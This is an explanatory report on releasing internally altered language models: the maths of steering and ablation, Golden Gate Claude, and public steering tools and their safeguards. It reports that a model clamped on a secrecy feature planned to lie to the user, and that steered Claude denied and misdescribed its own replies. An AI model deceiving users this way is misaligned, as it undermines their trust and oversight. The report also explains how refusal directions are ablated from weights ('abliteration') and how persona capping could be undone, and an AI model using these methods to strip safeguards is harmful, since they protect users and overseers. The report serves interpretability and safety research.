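# Releasing steered, ablated and abliterated AI models to the public

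## Changing a model from the inside and letting outsiders use it

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers usually shape its behaviour by training it on examples and giving it written instructions. Since about 2023, researchers have also looked for the numbers inside a model that correspond to a particular concept or habit, and changed them directly. Most models altered this way stay in the laboratory, but some reach the public. In May 2024, Anthropic let anyone use *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in most of its replies, for 24 hours. Other developers have published thousands of downloadable models after removing their tendency to refuse harmful requests. What outsiders can learn from an altered model and do with it depends on how its maker changed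 it and on the terms of access.

### Weights, activations and directions

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has fixed. They are stored in a file and stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights as it processes and generates a particular text. Braun (2026) describes the steps in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from the other tokens, so the vector for "bank" becomes different in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. The model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program selects a token, adds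 it to the text and repeats the process.

In current models each of these vectors often has more than a thousand entries, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many concepts correspond to a direction in that space, and the further the activations lie along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. In a classic example from the word vectors of the 2010s, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The general claim that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Braun separates a weak version, on which some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong version, on which nearly all are, and judges the strong version almost certainly false for today's language models. The methods below need only the weak version, but they fail where a concept isn't represented as a direction.

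There are two common ways to find a direction. The simpler is to run the model on texts that show the concept and on texts that do not, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models and found a refusal direction for each. The other way is to train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds activations from a few entries in a very large dictionary. Each entry is a direction, called a feature, and many features match something a person can name. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this method to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities,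 and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 130 papers and caution that an engineer looking for an honesty feature, for example, may not find one.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and internal changes

A system prompt is text that an operator places ahead of every conversation. The model takes it as input, just like the user's messages, and its weights don't change. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. This changes the weights until the outputs resemble those examples, but nobody specifies which internal concept should change.

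The person making an internal change starts from a concept, picks a direction for it and decides how much of it there should be. Anthropic drew both contrasts when it opened its demo, and called the alteration "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That fairly describes where the company intervened, but it is much less settled whether the effects on behaviour are equally confined. Internal changes also overlap with fine-tuning in practice. Wehner and colleagues describe several methods that train weights to reproduce activations someone has already altered.

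### Two operations, worked on one vector

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. If h is the vector at some layer, v the direction and λ the steering strength, the new vector is

h' = h + λv

A positive λ turns the concept up and a negative one turns it down. Ablation removes a direction altogether. With r a direction of length one,

h' = h − r(r·h)

The term r·h is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. It measures how far h lies along r, and the formula subtracts exactly that amount.

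Suppose a model's activations have only two entries. The activation is h = (2, 1), and the direction for refusal is r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The reading for refusal is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Steering along r with a strength of 3 gives (2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4), and the reading rises to 5. Ablation subtracts the original reading times r, which gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and the reading falls to 0.

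Steering with a strength of −2 would have produced the same result as ablation here, but only because the refusal reading happened to be 2. On another input, with h = (1, −0.5), the reading is 0.2. Steering would still subtract 2, taking the reading to −1.8, whereas ablation would subtract 0.2, taking it to zero.

Suppose the same two numbers also represent other concepts. The direction for danger is (0, 1), which partly overlaps with the refusal direction, and the direction for the language of the reply is (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the refusal direction.

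| State of the model | Activations | Refusal | Danger | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Steered, strength 3 | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Ablated | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | −0.6 | 1 |

The language reading stays the same, but the danger reading changes because the danger and refusal directions overlap. Their dot product is 0.8, so steering by 3 along the refusal direction raises danger by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and removing 2 units of refusal lowers it by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. A model with refusal removed this way would refuse less and also register danger less. An unintended change like this is called an off-target effect.

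Ablation also destroys information. The vector (2.6, 1.8) has a refusal reading of 3, and ablation turns it into (0.8, −0.6) as well. Two inputs that had different vectors in the original model now have the same one, and no later layer can recover the difference from it. Steering shifts every vector by the same amount, which preserves the differences between them, though a large enough shift takes the activations into a range that the later layers rarely received in training. In a real model, ablation removes one dimension among thousands, so the damage can be small, depending on what else used that dimension.

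Wehner and colleagues collect several real examples of such overlaps. In one, steering a model towards happiness made it refuse fewer harmful requests, and in another, steering towards gender awareness increased bias about age.

### What can be switched off and what cannot

Steering happens in the software that runs the model. At each step, the software computes the activations, adds λv and passes the result on. Setting λ to zero immediately restores the original model, and an operator can use a different λ for each user or request. Ablation can be done the same way.

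Ablation can also be built into the weights. Arditi and colleagues replace every matrix W that writes into the activations with W − r(rᵀW), which removes the direction r from everything the matrix can output. They prove that the edited model behaves exactly as the original does under ablation at run time, but the edited file needs no special software and works wherever the original did. A model whose refusal direction has been removed from the weights is called abliterated.

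Once such a file is public, the publisher or hosting site can delete the web page but not the complete copies people have already downloaded. Open-weight models have this problem even before they are modified, because anyone can download the original weights, find a direction, and steer with it or ablate it without permission. When a model exists only on its developer's servers, outsiders can't access its activations unless the developer lets them.

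### Forms of access

Five arrangements cover most of the cases in which outsiders have used altered or less restricted models.

| Form | What outsiders receive | Who controls the model | Who sees the conversations | Can the maker withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted demo | A chat with one altered model on the maker's servers | The maker | The maker, and anyone to whom users show them | Yes, at any time |
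| Public steering tool | An interface in which users choose directions and strengths | The operator runs the model; users set the change | The operator | Yes, unless others can run their own copy |
| Trial with recruited participants | Conversations under a study plan | The researchers | The researchers, on terms the participants accept | Yes; access ends with the study |
| Published weights | The whole model as a file | Whoever downloads it | Only the person or company running the copy | No |
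| Vetted access | A less restricted model, after a check of identity and purpose | The developer | Usually the developer, depending on the contract | Yes, for each user separately |

These arrangements produce different kinds of evidence. The maker of a demo gets full logs, while the public sees only the exchanges that users chose to post, which are likely to be the strange and funny ones. Researchers who run a trial can randomly assign people to an altered or unaltered model and compare the groups. The publisher of a weights file may learn how many times people downloaded it, but almost nothing about what they did with it.

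Developers let outsiders use modified models for several reasons, which call for different kinds of access. Anthropic wanted to show people what its work on model internals could do, and a single day on its own servers was enough for that. Others want to expose faults. Arditi and colleagues, for example, released their code and presented the refusal edit as evidence of how brittle current safety training is. Outside researchers usually need more than a chat window. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) published their data sets along with dictionaries of steering directions built from about 16,000 concepts. Another aim is to give ordinary users control, and Wehner and colleagues suggest that people who can adjust the steering themselves may gain a feel for how the models work. A steering tool serves that purpose much better than a fixed demo.

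### How unevenly steering works

All of these purposes assume that the change does roughly what its label promises. Studies from 2025 found that it often does not.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model, using questions with two possible answers. They measured how far steering shifted the model's preference towards the answer that matched the behaviour. Steering shifted it the right way on average, but the wrong way for about a third of the individual questions, with the share ranging from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others. A steering vector is an average of many differences between pairs of examples, and how closely those differences align explains much of this variation. Steering works when they point in a similar direction, because otherwise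 their average is close to meaningless.

How well steering works also depends on the kind of behaviour. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 targets and had another model grade the answers from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8, while prompting the same model to play the part scored 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. They attribute this to a vector being able to amplify a disposition but not supply biographical knowledge. As they increased the steering strength, the target trait grew and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Averaged over all trials, relevance to the user's question was 44.0 with steering and roughly 80 with prompting.

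Results from one model also may not carry over to another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) re-examined three methods that their inventors had tried on only a few models. Two of them insert a vector meant to make the model perform a task, such as translation, without examples. Of up to 36 models from 14 families, many did not improve and some got worse, even after extensive tuning.

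Whether steering works better than plain instructions is more contested. Wu and colleagues tested methods on 500 concepts, scoring outputs from 0 to 2 on how well they expressed the concept, answered the question and read fluently. Prompting averaged 0.894, the best steering method 0.543 and sparse autoencoder features 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark underestimated those features. With better selection and labelling, the features came close to the reference score of LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, although LoRA trailed prompting in the original results. By contrast, a survey by Wehner and colleagues found that steering and related methods controlled behaviour better than prompting in 18 comparisons and worse in 7. They warn, however, that most of those comparisons come from papers proposing a new steering method.

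The broadest test so far favours prompting. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two small Gemma models and measured side effects on knowledge, reasoning, bias, safety and style. No activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects, and these generally grew as the steering got stronger. Very weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, which is easier to explain if directions in the model overlap than if steering degrades the model generally. They also tested vectors built from English examples on questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, the vectors mostly still had the intended effect, but for 11 of the 13 methods tested this way, the answers strayed further from the question than they had in English. A developer who tests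 an altered model only in English can therefore underestimate how poorly it will work for people who use other languages.

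## Golden Gate Claude: one day of public access in May 2024

On 21 May 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a paper on the features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then its medium-sized commercial model. The paper briefly described what happened when the researchers turned the model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge up very high. A public demo then let people try the result themselves. TestingCatalog's *Introducing Golden Gate Claude* dates the demo to 23 May.

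### How Anthropic found the feature

Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the model's middle layer. The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the largest. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, so a researcher can look for a concept by running the model on a short text about it and checking which features are most active. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active was the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The next were features for the word "bridge" in several languages, for phrases containing "Golden Gate", for the names of particular bridges, and for landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

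They then checked whether the name fitted the feature. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated about 1,000 activations of the feature on a scale from 0 (the text has nothing to do with the bridge) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored high, while weak ones also occurred on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions. On average, it was the most active feature for the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to a picture of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

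*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online, objects that the feature's name describes only its strongest activations. By Anthropic's own ratings, the median text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The objection weakens the demo less than the paper, because the demo pushed the feature to the end of its range, where the name fits best. It is still unclear what else the feature represents.

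Anthropic lists Alcatraz Island and Ghirardelli Square, both in San Francisco, among the concepts with features close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Their directions overlap with the bridge direction, which may be why the altered model wrote so much about fog, seawater and San Francisco, although any text about the bridge tends to mention those subjects.

### Setting the feature to ten times its maximum

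When the autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector from features, it leaves a remainder that it can't explain. Templeton and colleagues kept the remainder as it was, replaced the value of one feature with a fixed number, and passed the result to the later layers. They call this clamping. If x is the original vector, f(x) the feature's normal value, d its direction and c the value the researcher has chosen, the new vector is

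x' = x + (c − f(x))d

Clamping sets the feature's value to c on every word. When a word is unrelated to the bridge, f(x) is zero, so clamping is the same as steering with strength c. Clamping adds less when the word already activates the feature.

They measured c in multiples of the highest value the feature had reached on the autoencoder's training data. At a setting of 10, clamping raises the feature from 0 to 10 on an unrelated word and from 1 to 10 on the strongest mention of the bridge in that data. They applied the change to every token, including those in the user's message. The later layers therefore received the same very strong bridge signal whatever the text was about, and this feature no longer distinguished mentions of the bridge from other text.

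In the paper, the researchers used a setting of 10 for the bridge feature, and the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They usually had to push a feature beyond its normal range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related features at once, while they were changing only one. They typically tried settings between −10 and 10, so the bridge example was at the top of that range. At around 100, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

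Anthropic's announcement of the demo doesn't give the steering strength, so the public model may have run at ten times the feature's maximum activation or at some other setting.

### Twenty-four hours on claude.ai

Anthropic put the demo on its ordinary chat site. Users had to click a Golden Gate logo at the right of the page to reach it, so nobody got the altered model by default. In its announcement, Anthropic described the demo as a research demonstration and warned that the model might behave in unexpected, "even jarring", ways. A notice under each reply described the model as experimental and read, "Don't expect 'reasonable' responses from this model." Users often copied the notice along with their conversations, so it still appears in some transcripts.

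Anthropic said in its announcement that the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll if a user asked how to spend $10. If asked for a love story, it would write one about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic added that the same techniques can change the strength of features related to dangerous code, crime and deception, and hoped that further research would make models safer. It took the demo down about a day later.

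### What users recorded

The programmer Simon Willison (2024) recorded two of the model's replies in a weblog post titled *Golden Gate Claude*. When he asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate", for the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". When he asked for chocolate-covered pretzels, it replied in the format of a normal recipe, with a list of ingredients and seven numbered steps, but nobody could have made pretzels from it. The ingredients included a box of "Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks" and a gallon of seawater, one step required a hot air balloon or helicopter, and the text contained the non-word "divtain".

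Issa Rice, under the username riceissa, posted a much longer conversation on 24 May, *golden gate claude, round 1* (2024), with 15 replies from the model. Early on, Rice asked the model who it was, and it answered that it was Claude, an AI made by Anthropic, and "particularly fascinated" by the bridge. In the paper's example, it had instead identified as the bridge itself.

Rice then asked the model why it was obsessed with the bridge, and it replied that it wasn't. When Rice asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it denied doing so and gave contradictory explanations. It called the impression an illusion, claimed that its first reply, which had begun by welcoming Rice to the Golden Gate Bridge, hadn't mentioned the bridge, and said it had mentioned the bridge later because it had decided to be whimsical.

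Rice then started a game, asking for ten replies that mentioned neither San Francisco nor the bridge. The model agreed, promising not to mention "the iconic San Francisco bridge". When Rice asked how it was doing, it described fog and sea winds in "the bay area". When asked "who are you?", it mentioned both forbidden subjects. In a second round, it refused to give its location because that would mean discussing "the iconic bridge", added that it was nowhere near San Francisco, and then denied having mentioned San Francisco. In a third, it described the Golden Gate Bridge rising between rocky cliffs. After Rice pointed this out, it said it "clearly cannot resist" the subject and proposed to embrace it. Of the 15 replies, only the one about the fog named neither the bridge nor the city.

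The transcript isn't enough to establish whether the model intended one thing and was compelled to do another. The model's earlier replies were part of its input, so it had the information it needed to answer Rice correctly, but it answered wrongly. Unaltered models also give false accounts of themselves. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude, without any steering, to forget a word, it claimed it had, although its architecture makes that impossible. Rice kept asking about the bridge and didn't put the same questions to an unaltered Claude, so it is unknown how much of the denial came from the steering. Clamping could plausibly have contributed, since it gave the bridge feature the same value on every word of the conversation, whether or not that word concerned the bridge.

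The confession at the end may also come partly from fiction. When Templeton and colleagues asked the model about itself, they found active features for robots, entrapment, AI becoming self-aware, and people who answer "I'm fine" without meaning it. They warn that this doesn't show that the model is conscious or has malicious goals. If a model draws on stories about trapped machines when it describes itself, its lines about being unable to resist might not describe its internal state at all.

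Some of what Rice recorded had a precedent in the paper. The researchers had clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, and the model alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. They found this "unnerving", partly because the self-criticism suggested "an internal conflict of sorts". Anthropic therefore already knew that a strongly steered model could object to its own output. Rice's conversation also showed what happens when a user holds the model to a rule over many turns. The model accepted the rule, broke it, denied or admitted the breach, promised to do better and broke it again. The paper's steering examples are short and show no such cycle.

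### Amusement, affection and some criticism

Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024), most of them delighted. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, had complained that every minute without public access was "a minute wasted", and professed love for Anthropic once the demo opened. Kevin Roose, who had covered the paper for *The New York Times*, declared it the best language model and joked that people could stop making them. One reader responded to Mowshowitz's post with a pastiche of Borges in which the universe is an endless series of bridge spans. Willison found the demo "absurdly fun and weird" and wrote "We'll miss you, Golden Gate Claude" when it closed.

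Some people saw a use for it. Jonathan Mannhart found it motivating to talk to a chatbot that was excited about something, and wanted to choose the topic himself as a way to learn. Roon argued that future AI should be highly competent but have strange obsessions and never try to be human. Mowshowitz imagined game characters built from features, and users who could turn flattery down or brevity up, but added that it was easy to see how one might be creating a monster.

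A user called Jskf was less impressed, and wrote that steering at the current setting broke the model too much, making it misread questions as well as change the subject. Jskf wanted a slider for the strength. Mannhart agreed, and thought Anthropic had made the model useless on purpose. Anthropic did not offer a slider, but others later built their own steering tools. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (2025), for example, describes how David Louapre of the AI company Hugging Face tried to reproduce the demo with an open model and a different landmark.

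Mowshowitz mentions concern for the model itself in one sentence of his long post, where he notes that some people found it "a little disturbing to tie Claude up in knots like this". He doesn't name them or develop the point. Anthropic warned users what to expect but didn't raise any concern for the model. In his farewell, Willison is sad to lose a character that people had enjoyed, but he doesn't suggest that anyone had harmed it.

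Researchers argued mainly about the paper, and the demo was its best-known illustration. The Anthropic researcher Josh Batson discussed the experiment on the Hard Fork podcast episode *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024), and the programme's description called it a major breakthrough in understanding language models. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought much of the excitement came from people who had never heard of steering. He was impressed by the size of the steered model and the abstractness of some features, but thought they made the work different from earlier steering "in degree not kind".

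Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, was harsher. Before the paper appeared, he had published ten predictions about it, including a 95% chance that it would show hand-picked features turned up or down, and a 20% chance or less for most of the tests he thought would show practical value. All ten came out the way he expected. He worried that Anthropic's recent interpretability work might be better explained as "safety washing" than as practical safety research. Mowshowitz thought this standard unreasonable, since the paper tested whether the method worked at all and Casper wanted to know whether it beat the alternatives. But Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic's presentation encouraged people to expect too much.

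A much easier way to make a chatbot talk about the Golden Gate Bridge is to ask it to, as Atticus Geiger notes in the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*. But steering, unlike a prompt, can provide evidence about the model's internals. Anthropic had found the feature with an autoencoder that wasn't trained specifically to detect bridges, and had named it from the texts that activated it. Turning the feature up tested whether the name was accurate, and the model's talk of the bridge supported it.

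### Anthropic's tests of October 2024

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined whether steering was reliable enough to be useful. It tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology, taken from the same 34-million-feature autoencoder. The bridge feature was not among them. The researchers varied the steering strength from −20 to 20. They measured general ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They measured bias with BBQ, a benchmark covering nine kinds of social bias, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. They sampled ten answers to each question.

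Accuracy held up at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that. To the researchers' surprise, this "sweet spot" was the same for all 29 features. In an example from the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse while steering a feature for awareness of gender bias. At a strength of 5, the model completed the sentence with "she" and added a remark about nursing being historically female. At 12, it greeted the user and talked about men in elementary school teaching without completing the sentence.

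Anthropic doesn't say explicitly in the evaluation that a strength of 5 means five times the feature's maximum, as it did in the May paper. But the May paper used the same feature and sentence, and the model's reply at five times the maximum was very similar. If the scale is the same, the May paper's setting for the bridge feature was about twice the highest strength at which the tested features could be steered without harming general ability. Jskf's complaint that the demo misread questions would then be an early report of the decline that Anthropic later measured.

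Even inside the sweet spot, features had effects that their names didn't suggest. The table shows the change as the steering strength rose from −5 to 5.

| Feature | Effect on a related measure | Effect on a less related measure |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of gender bias | Gender bias score up 10% | Age bias score up 13% |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-abortion answers up 50% | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |
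| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers up 3.9% | |

Anthropic had chosen features by the texts that activate them, and points out that a feature's effect on output does not necessarily match those texts. The feature for opposition to abortion shifted answers about immigration more than five times as far as the feature about immigrants. The wording of the replies may explain the rise in gender bias, because a model that keeps bringing up gender may score as biased even when it is describing a stereotype.

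Two features worked better. Turning a multiple-perspectives feature up to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on the benchmark. A neutrality feature reduced bias in all nine categories but slightly reduced accuracy.

Durmus and colleagues found that prompts had side effects too. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when told to generally support abortion rights and 51.45% of the time when told to generally oppose abortion. Stronger prompts also didn't always have stronger effects. The model gave anti-abortion answers 83% of the time when told to generally oppose abortion, but only 68% when told to strongly oppose it. Spillover between political topics therefore comes partly from the model itself, and replacing steering with instructions wouldn't have removed it. The researchers considered their comparison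 of steering and prompting inconclusive.

They concluded that steering "may not yet be a reliable way to achieve targeted changes", and that developers would need to evaluate steered models carefully before deploying them. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an independent study from about the same time, describes its observations about steering in practice as similar. By October, Anthropic had evidence that even a "surgical" change inside a model can have widespread effects on what it writes.

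### What conversations and benchmarks can each detect

The October tests were more informative than the bridge demo about whether anyone should build products this way. They showed how damage depends on steering strength, and they found side effects that no user could have noticed in conversation. At a strength of 5, the reply about the nurse could pass for an ordinary chatbot's, and the rise in the model's age bias score appears only across a large number of questions. In the demo, the model's talk about the bridge would have made any such effect even harder to notice.

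The demo revealed behavior that multiple-choice tests can't show, such as the model promising to avoid a subject and then failing, or misdescribing what it wrote a minute earlier. Anthropic lists its reliance on such tests as a limitation and suggests having people judge the replies of steered models instead. Thousands of people may have done something like that informally in May, but without a scoring system or an unaltered model for comparison, their impressions remain anecdotes. Anthropic had the logs, but no systematic analysis of them is known.

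The surviving record is also limited to what users chose to post. Rice's conversation is more informative than most excerpts because it includes the unremarkable turns, but it is a single conversation in which Rice was testing the model's weak point.

The choice of feature also limits the lessons. An obsession with a bridge is harmless, and it is obvious after a reply or two even to someone who ignores the warning. Templeton and colleagues had also clamped a feature for secrecy to five times its maximum, and the model wrote a plan in its private notes to lie to the user. A public demo of that feature would have needed more than a label and a time limit, because it would have been much harder for people to tell when the feature was affecting the answers.

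## Steering tools open to anyone

Golden Gate Claude let the public try one feature for one day, at a strength Anthropic had chosen. Several organisations have since opened services that run open-weight models and let visitors choose the feature and the strength.

### What a Neuronpedia user can do

Neuronpedia is a free website for examining the insides of language models. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it, and the research group Decode Research runs it. According to its *Introduction*, users need no setup and no GPU, the kind of processor that large models normally require.

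According to Neuronpedia's *Steering* guide, the user picks a model, searches for a feature by typing words that might describe it, and sets the steering strength with a slider. The user then types a message and sees replies from the original and steered models side by side. Anyone can save a chat as a link, and fixing the random seed reproduces the output, so other people can check a result.

Besides using the features in the site's search, users can upload their own vector after signing in, and a programmer can send up to 240 steering requests an hour without opening the web page. By default the site adds the vector to the activations, but it also offers a method that multiplies the part of the activations lying along the vector by the chosen strength. At a strength of zero, this method is the same as ablation.

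A third method, capping, comes from a joint demo with Anthropic and is meant to make the model safer. For Anthropic's *Assistant Axis*, researchers recorded activations while models played 275 characters, from editor to ghost, and found the direction that separates a model's usual assistant persona from the rest. Capping limits activations only when they drift outside the assistant's normal range along that direction. It roughly halved harmful responses to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona to get around its safeguards, and it did not lower the model's scores on capability benchmarks.

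In the public version, *Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) placed the original and capped versions of Llama 3.3 70B side by side, each with an explanatory label. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) described the capped model as "not unbreakable of course" and invited readers to attack it and share the results. Neither Anthropic nor Neuronpedia appears to have published a tally of the attempts. The assistant direction also has its own page on Neuronpedia. Anthropic found that pushing models away from the assistant end made them more likely to take on other identities, so a user with a slider could presumably undo the protection as well as test it.

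Neuronpedia has few rules. Its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) forbids illegal use, but the operators add that they are "not sure how you could use Neuronpedia to do anything illegal". They last updated those terms in January 2025, ten months before steering opened for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model the site had supported until then, on 22 November, according to Neuronpedia's *Fall Update*. Neither the terms nor the steering guide mentions a filter on features, prompts or replies. The site stores steered chats so that it can reload them quickly, and other visitors can't browse them unless the user shares the link.

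### Goodfire's filtered services

Goodfire, a company that makes tools for interpreting models, was more restrictive. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a chat interface to Llama 3 8B that Goodfire opened in September 2024. The software showed users which features had contributed most to a reply, so they didn't have to guess at search terms. It also kept every change between the feature's highest value in Goodfire's sample data and the negative of that value. By comparison, Anthropic's published setting for the bridge feature was ten times that feature's highest value.

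Goodfire's researchers found when using the interface that some features steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar did almost nothing. One feature was usually enough to strengthen a behaviour, but suppressing it often took several. The autoencoder had found groups of features that respond to nearly the same text, so when one is turned down, the others may still produce the behaviour.

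At the end of 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, an API that let outside developers steer larger models, including Llama 3.3 70B. It counted the safety organisation Apollo Research and the testing company Haize Labs among its early users. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* demonstrated the service by asking the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while steering it towards pirate speech. At a strength of 0.4, the reply contained a few pirate phrases. At 0.6, the whole reply was in pirate style and most facts were right, though the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1, many facts were wrong, and measurements were in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was false, yet Claude, which graded the replies for coherence and pirate style, still gave a high score. An operator who relies on a grader like this could release a steered model without noticing that it gets facts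 wrong.

McGrath describes three safeguards in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*. Goodfire removed features connected with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, filtered prompts and replies, and considered requests from safety researchers for the removed features. It removed about 30% of the features for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures include dead features, which don't activate on anything, so the share removed for being harmful is unknown. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which the autoencoder had learned from a collection of real chatbot conversations.

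In January 2025, Goodfire published the autoencoders for both models as files, as described in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. According to the download page for the 70B model's autoencoder, Goodfire first removed "toxic features". This prevents people from coming across such a feature by accident, but it is a weak barrier to a determined person, who can download Llama's weights and find a direction for a missing concept without an autoencoder.

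Goodfire judged that releasing these autoencoders would not meaningfully increase risks such as biological weapons, because the leading open models weren't capable enough. That may have been reasonable in 2024, but the argument no longer supports releasing steering tools once open models become capable enough. By late November 2026, Neuronpedia's list of models included Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although users can steer only some of the models listed.

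In February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had deprecated its demo and API. Neuronpedia still lists Goodfire's autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B. The features that Goodfire deleted from the autoencoder file are missing there too, but Goodfire's checks on prompts and replies were part of its own service and aren't included in the file.

### Transluce's neuron interface

In 2024, Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, released Monitor, a public interface that works with neurons, the individual units of a network, instead of autoencoder features. Another AI model writes a description of what activates each neuron. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt rates these descriptions as equal to or slightly better than human-written ones.

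One visitor used it to correct a Llama model that had said the letter r occurs zero times in "berry". The visitor found active groups of neurons connected with currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, and suppressed them. The model then correctly answered two. This example covers only one question, and the visitor didn't report whether the same change helped with other words or made answers about India worse.

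Transluce has published a toolkit for describing and changing features. The toolkit is available on its code page, *Open & Scalable Technology for Understanding AI Systems*, so the method doesn't depend on Transluce's servers.

| Service | Blocked or filtered | Logged | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | No content filter documented | Steered chats, private unless shared | Running |
| Goodfire's preview and Ember | Harmful features, prompts and replies | Prompts and replies monitored; storage unclear | Deprecated |
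| Goodfire's published autoencoders | Harmful features | Nothing, when run on the user's own computer | 70B version listed on Neuronpedia |
| Transluce's Monitor | No filter documented | Unclear | Toolkit public; status of hosted version unclear |

### Rebuilding Golden Gate Claude with an open model

Louapre used Neuronpedia as the starting point for his Eiffel Tower Llama. He wanted to know why Anthropic's demo had worked so well even though AxBench had ranked autoencoder features among the weakest ways to steer. He chose Llama 3.1 8B, which is probably much smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, the model in Anthropic's demo.

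He searched the site for features about the tower and kept those whose most strongly activating texts clearly referred to it, rejecting features for Paris or for towers in general. This left 19 candidates in seven layers. Anthropic had used a middle layer, so he began with the only clear candidate in layer 15 of 32. That feature's highest recorded activation was 4.77.

The main difficulty with the slider was that the right setting depended on the question. When Louapre asked "Who are you?" at a strength of 8, the model claimed to be a large metal structure, but at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When he asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, while at 11 the model clearly mentioned the tower. Anthropic's range of five to ten times the maximum would have meant strengths of about 25 to 50 here, but anything above 20 nearly always broke the model. Louapre couldn't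 explain why much stronger steering had worked on Claude.

He then ran the model himself and tested a series of steering strengths on 50 prompts. Another model graded each reply out of 2 on each of AxBench's three criteria, which are concept, relevance and fluency. Weak steering changed almost nothing, and strong steering destroyed the text. The usable strengths fell in a narrow range between the two, around twice the feature's recorded maximum, or about half the typical size of the layer's activations. Even at the best strength he found, some prompts worked well while others failed completely.

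He used 400 other prompts to compare steering with prompting. The unsteered model, given a system prompt instructing it to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response, scored 1.67 overall, against 0.44 for the steered model. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which is zero whenever a reply gets zero on any of the three criteria, so complete failures greatly lowered the steered model's score. But the steered model also did worse on each criterion separately. Its fluency averaged 0.78, compared with 1.55 for the prompted model.

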